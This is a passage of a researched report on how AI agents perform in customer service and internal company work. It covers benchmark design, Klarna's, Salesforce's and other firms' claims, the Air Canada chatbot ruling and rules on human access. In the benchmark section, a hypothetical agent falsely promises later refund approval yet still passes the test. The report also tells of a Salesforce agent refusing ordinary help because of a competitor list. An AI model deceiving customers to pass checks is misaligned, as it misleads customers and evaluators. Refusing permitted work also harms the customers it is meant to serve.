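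The simulated customer can repeat a task, so the test can also measure consistency. Yao and colleagues measure it with pass^k, the chance that an AI agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts. Suppose two AI agents both succeed in 90% of attempts. One has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task, so its pass^8 is only 43% (0.9^8). The other always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%. A shop would much prefer the second, because it can learn which cases to send to a worker.

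In 2024, the best models completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop, their chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same test to study how errors build up over a long conversation. Typical failures include giving wrong information, breaking a policy and misunderstanding what the customer wants.

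The successor, τ²-bench, adds technical support for a telephone company. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes how the customer also has to act in these tasks, for example by changing a phone setting, so the AI agent has to guide someone else through part of the work. AI has almost solved the telecom part of the test. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 78.6% for 30 models.

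Scores on the airline tasks are lower. The best result in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was then about a year old. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many AI companies, runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host the models, so its ranking is a poor guide to what the newest AI can do.

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) covers a wider range of work with customer databases. The best AI agents of early 2025 completed about 58% of tasks that came as a single request, but only about 35% of those that required a conversation to get missing information. They were also poor at recognising confidential information. Instructions to protect it helped, but often made them worse at the task. The scores are old, but a shop still has to decide how much an AI agent may reveal to someone who says they have lost their order number.

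An AI agent with a high score may not do as well with real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had real people play the customer in the 165 original tasks and found that they behaved differently from the simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for people.

Simulated customers have clear instructions and no reason to stop before carrying them out, whereas real customers may forget which order the boots were in, send a blurred photograph, lie about when the sole came loose, or get angry and leave. In the boot shop, 8 customers out of 100 gave up, which a test using simulated customers who never give up would miss. Companies' containment figures don't reveal these customers either.

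The database check can also miss harm that a real customer would notice. An AI agent that correctly refused a refund but falsely promised later approval would leave the database as it should be, and it would pass if its reply also contained every required fact.

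## Company accounts: customer service

Companies can report outcomes that the experiments leave out, including how many people they still employ a year or two after adopting AI. But they have no control group, and they choose which figures to publish.

The people who make claims about AI in customer service usually have something to gain. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, made its best-known claims about AI while preparing to go public. Salesforce sells the kind of AI agent it uses to serve its own customers. Executives may prefer to blame job cuts on new technology rather than on weak business, and unions have reasons to argue that the technology doesn't work.

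A company can also truthfully publish very different percentages for the same results. Suppose half of the boot shop's customers use the chat window, where the AI agent closes 70% of requests and solves 50%, and the other half phone a person. The AI agent then closes 35% of all the shop's requests and solves 25%. If it mostly gets quick requests, it might save only 20% of the workers' time.

Companies also often report how many workers their AI is equivalent to. To calculate this, a firm has to assume how long a worker would have taken to handle the AI's cases and how many of those customers would otherwise have contacted a worker. The figure estimates the amount of work the AI handles, so it can rise without anyone losing a job.

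### Klarna's first month

In February 2024, Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to the announcement, published by FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and customers were as satisfied with it as with people. Klarna also reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

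Klarna's figure of 700 workers is hard to reproduce from its other figures. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours, while 700 people working 160 hours a month supply 112,000. Each worker would have needed almost four chats open at once, compared with two or three at Taobao. Perhaps the 11 minutes included waiting. Or perhaps Klarna assumed that people would have handled the AI's chats faster than the average chat. If so, some of the fall from 11 minutes to 2 would have happened because the AI got the easy questions.

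The 25% fall in repeat inquiries is the most interesting claim, because Alibaba's assistant for service workers had no effect on repeat contact. Without a comparison of similar requests, the fall could reflect better answers or easier questions, since a customer who asks for a payment date is less likely to come back than one who disputes a debt.

### Whose work the assistant did

TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* points out that the 700 figure is unrelated to the about 700 employees Klarna laid off in 2022. Many readers had taken it to be the number of people Klarna had dismissed.

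Most of the affected workers were employed by outsourcing providers rather than by Klarna. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, wrote on social media after the announcement that these providers had supplied an average of about 3,000 full-time workers for the company's customer service. He added that the providers employed some 200,000 people, so in the short term the workers would move to other clients. That is plausible when one client needs fewer people, but much less so if the other clients install similar software.

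The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but did the work of 700 of the 3,000 people, or 23%. Some of the difference must arise because people also handle telephone calls and other work outside chat, and some probably arises because the AI gets the shorter chats.

Klarna's own workforce was shrinking at the same time, for partly separate reasons. Siemiatkowski said in December 2024 that the company had stopped hiring a year earlier, before the assistant launched. Fortune (2024) reported that headcount had since fallen 22% to 3,500, mostly because Klarna did not replace people who left. He had promised the remaining employees some of the gains from AI in their pay.

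Klarna (2026) reported in February that by the end of 2025 its headcount was 49% lower than three years before and its revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million. These figures cover engineers, marketers, lawyers and any service staff on Klarna's payroll, but not service workers at outsourcing providers. A company can raise its revenue per employee just by outsourcing more work, so the ratio is a poor measure of what AI did to customer service.

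### Lower quality and new hiring

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost in organising its service and that quality had fallen as a result. He said customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna planned to hire people again, and Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* links the decision to customer complaints.

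The new jobs were part of a small pilot. Siemiatkowski compared it to Uber because people would log in from home and work when it suited them. He had in mind students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers. He hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand people Klarna still used through outsourcing providers. If the plan succeeded, most of the new jobs would replace outsourced jobs rather than work done by the AI.

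This admission seems to conflict with the claim of equal satisfaction a year earlier, but both could be true. Average ratings can stay the same while a minority of customers with difficult problems get much worse service, and customers who give up trying to reach a person may never fill in a survey. Siemiatkowski did not quantify the decline, so nobody outside the company can tell how large it was or whether the AI, the remaining workers or the handoff between them caused it.

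Klarna kept expanding its use of AI after this change, which news reports called a reversal. In its March 2025 share-sale filing, the company estimated that its AI assistant did the work of more than 800 full-time staff. Peers, in *Klarna's Measly AI Savings*, called the savings "pitifully small" for a company that had talked so loudly about AI. In September, when The Star published *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), finance chief Niclas Neglén said AI would improve service as well as cut costs.

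In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that Klarna's AI agent was now doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million, CXM (2025) reported. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had already criticised Klarna for having "overpivoted on their AI strategy", according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

If the $60 million is a yearly saving, it is about $70,000 for each of the 853 workers, which seems a lot for outsourced work. If it is the total since the launch, the saving is closer to $45,000 per worker per year. That is about the median American service worker's wage, and still high for work that providers can do from lower-wage countries.

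Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026, describes how the company's customer service now works. The AI assistant answers at any hour in more than 25 markets. Customers whose problems it cannot solve can ask for a person or request a callback. Klarna still has contracts with customer service agencies. It surveys customers who contact its first-line support by phone or chat about whether their problem was solved and whether they were satisfied.

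Klarna decided that its human service had been too cheap and too hard to reach, but it kept AI as the first point of contact, so "correction" is a fairer word than "reversal".

### What Klarna spends on service

Klarna's accounts provide a check on these claims, though the relevant line, "customer service and operations", includes some costs other than service. The yearly figures up to 2024 come from Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter that analysed the share-sale filing. Later figures come from Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

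| Period | Customer service and operations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million |
| 2023 | $240 million |
| 2024 | $203 million |
| First half of 2025 | $102 million |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million |

Klarna's costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by $37 million in 2024, its first year. The 2024 fall is close to the $40 million that Klarna had predicted, but a reader could not tell from the table alone when the AI arrived. Whatever cut costs in 2023 may have kept cutting them in 2024, or it may have stopped just as the assistant took over.

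Klarna's customer service costs have since stopped falling. In the second quarter of 2026 they were $58 million, up 14% from a year earlier. Revenue rose 27% over the same period, so service costs still fell as a share of revenue. But that revenue included a $69 million gain from selling loans to investors, and Klarna had no such gain the year before. Without it, revenue rose 18%, only a few points more than service costs. Exchange rates can also affect these figures, since Klarna has large operations outside the United States.

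The $60 million is money Klarna believes it would have spent without AI. It could be right, because a growing company gets more questions from customers. But the accounts don't show a $60 million fall in costs since the assistant's launch, and readers have to rely on Klarna's estimate of what its costs would otherwise have been.

### Salesforce and the missing 4,000

In a podcast interview published around the start of September 2025, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said that he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. He said that AI agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, with similar satisfaction scores. Salesforce sells these agents to other firms, so Benioff had a commercial reason to describe the results favorably.

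Salesforce then explained what had happened to the 4,000, saying that AI had reduced the number of support cases, that the company no longer needed to replace support staff who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and other customer-facing work.

That accounts for only part of the reduction. If "hundreds" means at most 900, more than 3,000 people left the support team another way. If 15% of support staff left each year, which would be low for a call centre but reasonable for technical jobs at a software company, a team of 9,000 would take more than three years to shrink to 5,000 without any replacements. Salesforce had put its AI agent on its help site less than a year before Benioff spoke. Either people left much faster than that, the company dismissed some of them, or the decline began before the agent was introduced.

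The equal satisfaction scores are also weak evidence that the AI did as well as people, because the two did not get the same questions. If customers with simple problems used the AI and were as happy as customers with hard problems who reached an engineer, the AI may have done worse than a person would have on the same simple problems. The 1.5 million conversations come to 300 for each of the 5,000 remaining people. If the count covers most of a year, that is little more than one per working day, so the people were either handling long technical cases or doing a lot of other work.

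Salesforce's numbers are more consistent with each other than Klarna's. AI handled half of the conversations, and the support staff fell by 44%. The staff figure is also based on a count of employees, which is harder to get wrong than Klarna's estimate of equivalent workers.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, had to withdraw its claim within weeks. In July 2025, it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of them were on the phone line for customer inquiries, where the bank had installed an AI "voice bot". The bot sorts incoming calls, and Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes the bank's argument that "automating simple queries" made help easier and faster to get.

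The bank said the bot had reduced calls to staff by about 2,000 a week, which is about nine per working day for each of the 45 jobs. If a call and the notes afterwards take ten minutes, nine calls are an hour and a half of work. Even if the bank's count was correct, the reduction could have justified removing only about ten jobs, unless the calls were unusually long.

The Finance Sector Union also denied that the work had fallen, saying in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

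On 21 August, the bank reversed the job cuts, saying that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). Information Age reported that the bank called its decision an error. According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of an Australian Financial Review report, the bank conceded that workloads had increased, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff.

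The 45 workers could keep their jobs, look for other jobs at the bank or leave. In The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, said the workers had already endured weeks of stress and accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. A bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while customers make 3,000 more than before, for example because of a new fraud or a change to an app. Neither side published the weekly totals needed to check. The bank withdrew the job cuts but did not say it would remove the bot, so the episode is evidence of bad planning more than of failed technology.

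This is also the only one of the four cases in which someone with access to the workplace could challenge the company's figures before a tribunal. Outsourced workers rarely have such a person or a tribunal to go to, which may partly explain why the people who did the work didn't challenge Klarna's figure of 700.

### Uber cuts first

Uber announced on 22 July 2026 that it would cut 10% of the staff in its customer service division, which it calls community operations. *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026) describes the cuts as a choice of AI over people, though Uber's own explanation is less direct.

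A spokesperson said that Uber wanted to simplify operations, have people work together in person and continue to introduce AI. 凤凰网's *Uber客户服务部门裁员10%* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Bloomberg, also describes a memo in which the vice-president in charge of the division told staff that the organisation had become too complicated and divided. She wrote that it had made some progress with AI but could not build advanced technology on fragmented processes.

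Uber therefore said that it needed a simpler organisation before AI could do more, not that AI already did the work of the people it was dismissing. This argument is at least consistent with the theory of task chains, in which a firm gains little from AI until it rearranges the steps around the technology. But a firm could make the same argument for almost any reorganisation, and outsiders can't test it until later.

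Along with the cuts, Uber ordered remote employees in the division to move to designated offices, according to Prokerala's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026). Some will probably resign instead, so the division may shrink by more than 10%, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the same report, this was the first time Uber had directly tied job cuts to its AI strategy. The company had earlier said only that AI would slow its hiring.

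Uber gave no containment rate, satisfaction score or number of cases, so its announcement is good evidence of what managers intend but provides almost no evidence of what AI can do.

### Routine requests, then hiring, then the hard cases

Klarna and Salesforce both gave AI the routine requests and kept people for the rest. Each then either stopped replacing staff who left or bought fewer hours from its providers. This left a smaller group of people to handle the requests that AI passes on.

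Firms have good reasons to begin by freezing hiring. Call centres lose so many workers each year that a firm can shrink quickly without paying anyone to leave. A freeze is also easy to undo, because the firm can advertise the jobs again if the AI makes too many mistakes. Commonwealth Bank instead tried to cut 45 existing jobs before it knew how much work was left, and had to reverse the decision publicly. When firms start with a freeze, the first people to lose out are often those who would have been hired the next year, and no company reports how many there are.

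In the last stage, a firm needs fewer people, but they need time and discretion to handle difficult cases. Klarna's annual report says that first-line staff can settle simple complaints, while specialists take complex or serious ones. Staff can offer payment holidays to customers who are ill or bereaved, and write off a debt when the circumstances justify it. A firm that paid for its human service by the minute would have reason to rush these cases. Klarna's trouble in 2025 may have come from reaching this stage with an organisation designed to answer simple questions cheaply.

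These four companies are not a fair sample. They are large and well known, and reporters cover them because they have done something dramatic. A firm that tries an AI agent, finds that customers hate it and switches it off has no reason to publicize the failure.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company that replaces its service workers also remains responsible for what its AI tells customers, as a small Canadian case illustrates. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page whose rules did not allow applications after travel.

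Moffatt bought two flights for more than 1,600 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund within the week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

The case went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a question of negligent misrepresentation. Under that rule, a customer has to show that:

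- the company owed the customer a duty of care;
- it gave information that was untrue or misleading;
- it was careless in doing so;
- the customer reasonably relied on the information;
- the customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal person. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to know which part of a company's website to believe.

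The airline had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was for the fares and the rest for interest and fees. That is trivial for an airline, but the months of emails and the hearing must have cost it far more than the refund would have. The earlier cost example used an average of $40 per wrong closure, which can hide a few cases like this one.

The ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked or what it had done to keep it accurate, and did not submit the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company might have won, and the ruling does not settle how much testing would count as reasonable care. Moffatt used the chatbot on 11 November 2022, more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older kind that followed an outdated script. A firm can fix that kind of error by correcting a sentence, but a language model can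 invent a rule even after answering correctly many times.

The customer must also have lost something by relying on the answer. If the boot shop's AI agent tells a shopper that every pair can be returned within 90 days for any reason, and the shopper buys the boots because of that, the case looks much like Moffatt's. If the agent falsely promises to approve a $180 refund for boots the customer bought weeks ago, the customer would have to show what they lost by relying on the promise. Many bad answers from AI agents are likely to be of this second kind, and the firm then faces no penalty beyond an angry customer.

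### Rules on reaching a person

The Air Canada ruling compensated a customer for a mistake. Other rules try to ensure that customers can reach a person, and they differ widely between countries.

Spain has gone furthest, with a customer service law passed in December 2025 that covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications. They may not rely on automated answering alone, and customers who phone can ask for a person. Companies should answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. The law gave them a year to adapt, so the full obligations begin at the end of December 2026.

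The European Union has no single rule of this kind, but several of its laws apply to particular situations. Under its data protection law, a person can object to a decision made by software alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and can demand that a human review it. Freezing a bank account would probably qualify, while refusing a refund on boots probably wouldn't. Since June 2026, people who buy financial services online through tools such as chatbots have had the right to ask for a person before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a way to contact them that is not purely automated.

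US federal law regulates access to human customer service by industry. A 2024 aviation law requires airlines to give customers free access to live staff at any hour, by telephone, chat or text message. There was no general right to reach a person when Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. Their bill would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a worker in the United States on request.

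Rules like these limit how far a firm can push containment. In the earlier example, AI-first service cost $5.20 a case and saved 80 cents. If an extra 10% of customers ask for a person, workers' time costs another 75 cents a case, which cuts the saving to 5 cents. But some of those customers would otherwise have received a wrong answer, at an average cost of $40 each. If that is true of more than about one in five of them, the firm saves money by offering a person, even if no law requires it.

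## Company accounts: internal work

Employees who get a bad answer from their own firm's help desk rarely complain in public or take the firm to a small-claims tribunal. Outsiders therefore learn about AI inside firms mostly from the firms themselves, some of which sell the software. Their figures are still useful because readers can often check one against another.

### Help desks

Salesforce has published a great deal about its internal use of AI agents, since it tries them on its own 76,000 employees. Its IT help desk receives about 25,000 requests a month. An employee who couldn't log in used to start with an older chatbot, which sorted requests and suggested basic fixes. Anyone with a harder problem then waited 27 to 30 hours on average for a service worker. Now the employee describes the problem in Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. An AI agent searches the help articles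 and explains the steps or links to the right page, such as the one for resetting a password. If that doesn't work, a service worker takes over and can read the whole conversation.

In May, Salesforce (2025) reported that AI handled 40% of IT support cases and expected it to resolve 75% by the end of the year. The share did not reach 75%. Slack later put it at 35%, and Salesforce's *How Does the Agentic Enterprise Really Work?* repeated that figure in early 2026. The 40% was probably not a share of all requests. The AI agent had resolved 9,500 cases in what seems to have been its first two months, when the help desk would have received about 50,000, so its share was closer to 19%.

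Those 9,500 cases saved $57,000, or $6 each. Slack instead reports a saving of 16,800 hours a year. That is exactly 45 minutes for each of 35% of the AI agent's 64,000 conversations, so the figure probably depends on an assumption about how long a person would have taken. The two savings are hard to compare, because if 45 minutes of work cost only $6, the help desk's staff would be earning $8 an hour. The percentages are hard to compare too. Slack's *Customer Zero at Scale* also reports 35%, but as the reduction in the average time an IT case takes. Salesforce expects to eliminate 70% of one kind of IT request, which amounts to only hundreds of basic cases a year.

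Salesforce employees with a human resources question used to search a library of articles, and those who found no answer filed a request. A human resources worker then looked through several systems, which took a day and a half on average. Now an AI agent answers in Slack. It can also produce letters confirming employment, which employees need for a loan or a lease. According to Salesforce's *1 Year, 70,000 Users*, 97.7% of sessions end without a request to staff.

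That containment rate looks less impressive given that employees settled 96% of their questions with the articles alone before the AI agent was introduced. The two figures may not count the same things, but they suggest that AI mostly replaced searching the articles. The AI agent held over 300,000 conversations in its first year, while basic cases, of which there were about 103,000, fell by 20%. That is roughly one case fewer for every 12 to 15 conversations. The AI agent also handles about 18,000 of the employment letters a year, so if staff used to write them, the letters could account for most of the fall. The larger gain may be the time saved by employees who no longer wait days for a letter.

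### Invoices, expense claims and purchases

A help desk mostly gives out information, whereas an approval process ends with the firm spending money. In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) study several such processes, including one at a large American logistics company that receives over 100,000 invoices a year from the repair shops that maintain its refrigerated trailers. The invoices arrive by email, fax and telephone. Seven full-time employees used to collect them, match each to one of 750 templates, check the work, type the details into the company's accounting system and bill the client. The process now needs two people, because software turns each invoice into text, a language model matches it to a shorter list of templates, and the software enters the result.

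The system is 85% accurate. If that means it gets 85% of invoices right, it makes mistakes on about 15,000 a year, or 30 per working day for each of the two people. They can manage that if the software flags the doubtful ones. If it doesn't, they would have to check 400 invoices a day between them, or leave the repair shops and clients to find the mistakes. The company's president was happy with 80%, because the aim was to save money immediately and clear the backlog.

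*MADP* (2026), written by the makers of another system, compares three ways of processing documents. Doing the work by hand takes 23 people. AI alone takes 4 and is 85% accurate, while AI with people checking its work takes about 7 and is 98.5% accurate. Adding about three people therefore removes nine errors in ten. The count of 4 leaves out whoever corrects the errors later, so AI alone may not save any labour compared with AI and checkers.

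Much of the time an approval takes is spent waiting. *FinRobot* (2025), a paper on AI agents for corporate finance, covers employees' expense claims, which used to pass through five steps in sequence. Software now checks the receipt and the budget as soon as the employee uploads the document, and the checks and approvals run at the same time. The developers report that a claim now takes 4.25 hours instead of 2.5 days, and that the approval stage fell from 24 hours to 4. Not all of this improvement is due to AI, because a firm could have let its approvers work at the same time without it.

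Automation can go further in purchasing, because the firm finds out quickly whether it bought the right amount. In one of Pereira and colleagues' cases, a supermarket chain with about two dozen stores, a buyer used to place orders by instinct and whatever data was available. Software now forecasts sales of each product in each store, compares them with stocks and suppliers' delivery times, and decides what to order. According to the project's leader, waste fell by 40%, empty shelves fell by 80%, and the operating margin doubled. The software replaced the buyer, but most of the benefit came from its making thousands of daily decisions that no buyer had time to make.

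### Work that nobody did before

Following up sales leads is a purer case of this. A lead is a person or firm that has shown interest in a product, for example by signing up for an online seminar. Salesforce's salespeople used to contact only the most promising leads. Now an AI agent writes to leads, answers their questions, works out whether they might buy and books a meeting with a salesperson. One customer replied that the seminar had been disappointing. The agent apologised, sent the information the customer had wanted and went on to discuss a purchase, which led to a sale.

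In its first year, the AI agent worked on 43,000 leads and produced $1.7 million of "pipeline" from dormant ones, according to Salesforce. Pipeline is the value of sales that a company hopes to make. If all 43,000 leads were dormant, that is about $40 of pipeline per lead. If a quarter of the pipeline turned into sales, each lead would bring in about $10 on average. A salesperson who costs $50 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each lead would cost $12.50 per lead, so it would make sense to ignore dormant leads. An AI agent that costs $1 per lead would make the same work worthwhile. The shopping platform whose AI agent answered questions before a purchase gained in the same way.

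A Salesforce executive has spoken of revenue from 100 million previously untouched leads. At 43,000 a year, the AI agent would need more than 2,000 years to reach them all. Salesforce's other figures are also in the tens of thousands of leads and hundreds of meetings, so the 100 million is closer to the number of leads available than the number contacted. Some of the dormant leads would also have come back without a message. A company can measure how many by leaving a random half of its leads alone, but Salesforce's figures include no such comparison. The figures also omit the burden on the people who receive the messages. Salesforce says that dormant leads may lead to a sale one time in a thousand, so nearly all recipients get an email they probably didn't want.

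Counting new work as replaced labour exaggerates how many workers AI has replaced. Pereira and colleagues describe a six-person security team that handled 1,500 computer alerts a month and neglected the less urgent ones. With AI, 1.5 people cover 40,000 alerts a month. At the old rate, that would have taken 160 people, so the company could claim that its AI does the work of 158 employees, though it would never have hired that many. The AI freed 4.5 people, and the company moved them to other security work. Klarna's figure of 853 workers may be partly inflated in the same way.

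### What happened to the staff

IBM has made the best-known claim that savings from replacing staff with AI in one department pay for jobs in another. In May 2025, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of some human resources staff. Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers* quotes the Journal's figure of "a couple hundred", while other reports say several hundred. IBM's internal AI agent, AskHR, automates 94% of routine human resources tasks, such as providing pay statements, according to Entrepreneur's *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*. In PYMNTS's *IBM CEO*, Krishna says "our total employment has actually gone up" because AI left more money for areas such as programming and sales.

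Both statements can be true without much connection between them. IBM had about 270,300 employees, so 200 jobs are less than 0.1% of its workforce. Even if each job cost $100,000 a year, cutting them would save $20 million a year, enough for perhaps 150 programmers. Total employment at a company that size rises or falls for other reasons. Krishna was also counting jobs, not people, and a new programming job does little for a human resources worker who can't program. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, notes that IBM did not say when it made the cuts. Krishna said in 2023 that IBM would slow or pause hiring for work that AI could do, so some of the jobs may have gone unfilled after people left.

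Pereira and colleagues give a wider view, although not a representative one. They interviewed executives and project leaders about 51 uses of AI at 41 organisations, and included only those that had succeeded. Cutting staff was the main result in 45% of cases. In the rest, firms moved people to other work, avoided hiring or made no reduction, which supports IBM and Salesforce's claim that firms can redeploy people. The researchers suspect that the 45% may be a minimum, because firms were still learning to use the technology.

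The study also suggests that talk of AI agents running whole departments is premature. Only 20% of the cases, about ten, used AI that completed multi-step tasks by itself. Those cases had a median productivity gain of 71%, compared with 40% for simpler systems that automated most of the work. But firms gave AI agents tasks that suited them, with high volumes and mistakes that people could fix, so gains on other tasks would probably be smaller. The people who ran the projects, and sometimes the suppliers, provided the numbers. For example, much of the invoice story came from an executive at a technology company. Brynjolfsson also co-founded a company that helps firms measure what they gain from AI.

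### Klarna's own software

Klarna tried to change the software its staff use as well as the number of staff. Salesforce Ben reported that in 2024 Siemiatkowski said the company had "just shut down Salesforce" and would soon do the same with Workday, its human resources software. Many people took this to mean that AI now did the work of the two products, as the theory that business logic moves into AI agents would predict.

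Mitchell (2024), in *Klarna Didn't Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI*, reported that Klarna had replaced Workday with Deel, another rented product, and Salesforce's customer-records system with a mixture of bought and home-made tools. Klarna still paid Salesforce for Slack.

Siemiatkowski corrected the story in 2025. He wrote that his remarks had come from a leaked recording and that he was "tremendously embarrassed" when someone asked Benioff about them on stage. ITPro reports that Klarna had also dropped around 1,200 other rented software services because its information had become scattered and hard to search. Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had not replaced this software with a language model, and that storing customer records in one would have limits.

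Runtime's *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS* explains what Klarna built, relying mostly on its database supplier, Neo4j. Klarna moved its information into a graph database, which stores records and the links between them, such as those from a customer to a payment and from the payment to a complaint. Employees ask questions in ordinary language, and a language model finds the answers there. Klarna therefore still has systems of record, but it has changed which ones it uses and who controls them. The figure of 1,200 is the number of products, not the amount of money, and many of the products may have been small.

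He has since returned to the stronger claim. According to the title of a February 2026 interview, 20VC's *Klarna CEO* (2026), systems of record will die. In the interview, he says the real threat to software companies is falling switching costs. Klarna's experience supports his point about switching better than it supports the title's prediction. But unlike the boot shop, Klarna has its own engineers to build replacements.

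### What firms had to do first

Klarna's consolidation was partly meant to clean up its data, and other firms had to do similar work before AI was useful. In Pereira and colleagues' study, 61% of the successful projects followed a failed one, though firms seldom count the failed attempt as part of the cost of the successful one. When the researchers asked what had been hardest, 77% of the answers concerned problems other than the technology, such as poor data, redesigning the process and persuading people to change.

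The logistics company first had to work out its own rules. It had 750 invoice templates, most of them repetitive, because nobody had ever reviewed them. Experienced staff then checked thousands of the AI's results and explained every mistake, in addition to their normal work. The boot shop would likewise need someone to write down what a sensible worker does when a sole comes loose on day 91.

Salesforce already had its rules in writing, but they contradicted one another. Its human resources library had more than 1,000 articles, many out of date. People knew which ones to ignore, but the AI agent took them all literally and sometimes gave wrong answers. Staff archived hundreds of articles and made the rest longer, because AI needs context that a human reader can do without. The IT help desk cut its library from more than 2,000 articles to 600. Customer data needed cleaning up too. The AI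 sales agent answered "I don't know" to 30% of requests for details about a lead before the clean-up, and to less than 10% afterward.

Firms don't need perfect data to begin, though. Only 6% of the projects Pereira and colleagues studied had fully ready data. In the others, language models often helped fix the data by reading scanned documents and call transcripts.

Too many rules can also cause trouble. Salesforce once told its customer AI agent not to discuss a list of competitors. The list included Microsoft, so the agent refused to help customers connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams. The company replaced the list with a general instruction to act in its own and its customers' best interests. An instruction like this is better suited to conversations than to payment limits. Salesforce's teams also rushed to build more than 200 AI agents at first, and the company later cut the number by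 half.

Permissions matter more for an AI system that serves employees than for one that serves a shop's customers, because the internal system may hold everyone's pay. Salesforce's AI agent for employees shows people only information they already have permission to see. A separate agent for managers could use only an approved set of documents about pay, and could not recommend a salary or discuss individuals. Its first version was so restricted that it struggled with detailed questions, and the team had to give it more specific documents.

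Finally, someone has to take responsibility for mistakes. Salesforce's AI prepares the paperwork for 95% of promotions, but managers decide who gets one. People also handle bereavement and hiring decisions. Other AI grades the answers that the company's AI agents give customers, and "evaluation managers" review the failures. According to Salesforce, one team doubled its group of evaluators by recruiting from the support staff.

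Legal, human resources, risk and compliance departments were the most frequent source of resistance in Pereira and colleagues' study, at 35%, ahead of the people who would use the AI, at 23%. These departments often take the blame when something goes wrong. They became more helpful when they helped supervise the AI and when they knew they would not be blamed if it failed. But then no one is responsible for failures unless the firm gives that responsibility to someone else. Salesforce's AI agent for managers answered about 3,000 questions in one pay round with 74% accuracy, while requests to human resources fell by half. If a quarter of those answers were wrong, some managers probably passed mistakes on to their staff without knowing it.

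## Market evidence: software prices, revenues and shares

A firm that replaces some of its service workers usually still rents software for the rest, so its AI agents also change what the software vendor earns. Suppose a large customer pays a vendor $150 a month for each of 1,000 seats. The customer then buys AI agents from the same vendor, cuts to 600 seats and pays $1 for each of the 50,000 requests the AI resolves every month. Computing costs the vendor 40 cents per request.

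| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| AI resolutions | – | $50,000 |
| Revenue | $150,000 | $140,000 |
| New computing cost | – | $20,000 |
| Left for the vendor | $150,000 | $120,000 |

The vendor's revenue falls by 7%, but what it keeps after computing costs falls by 20%. At this volume, it would have to charge $1.60 a resolution to get back to the original $150,000.

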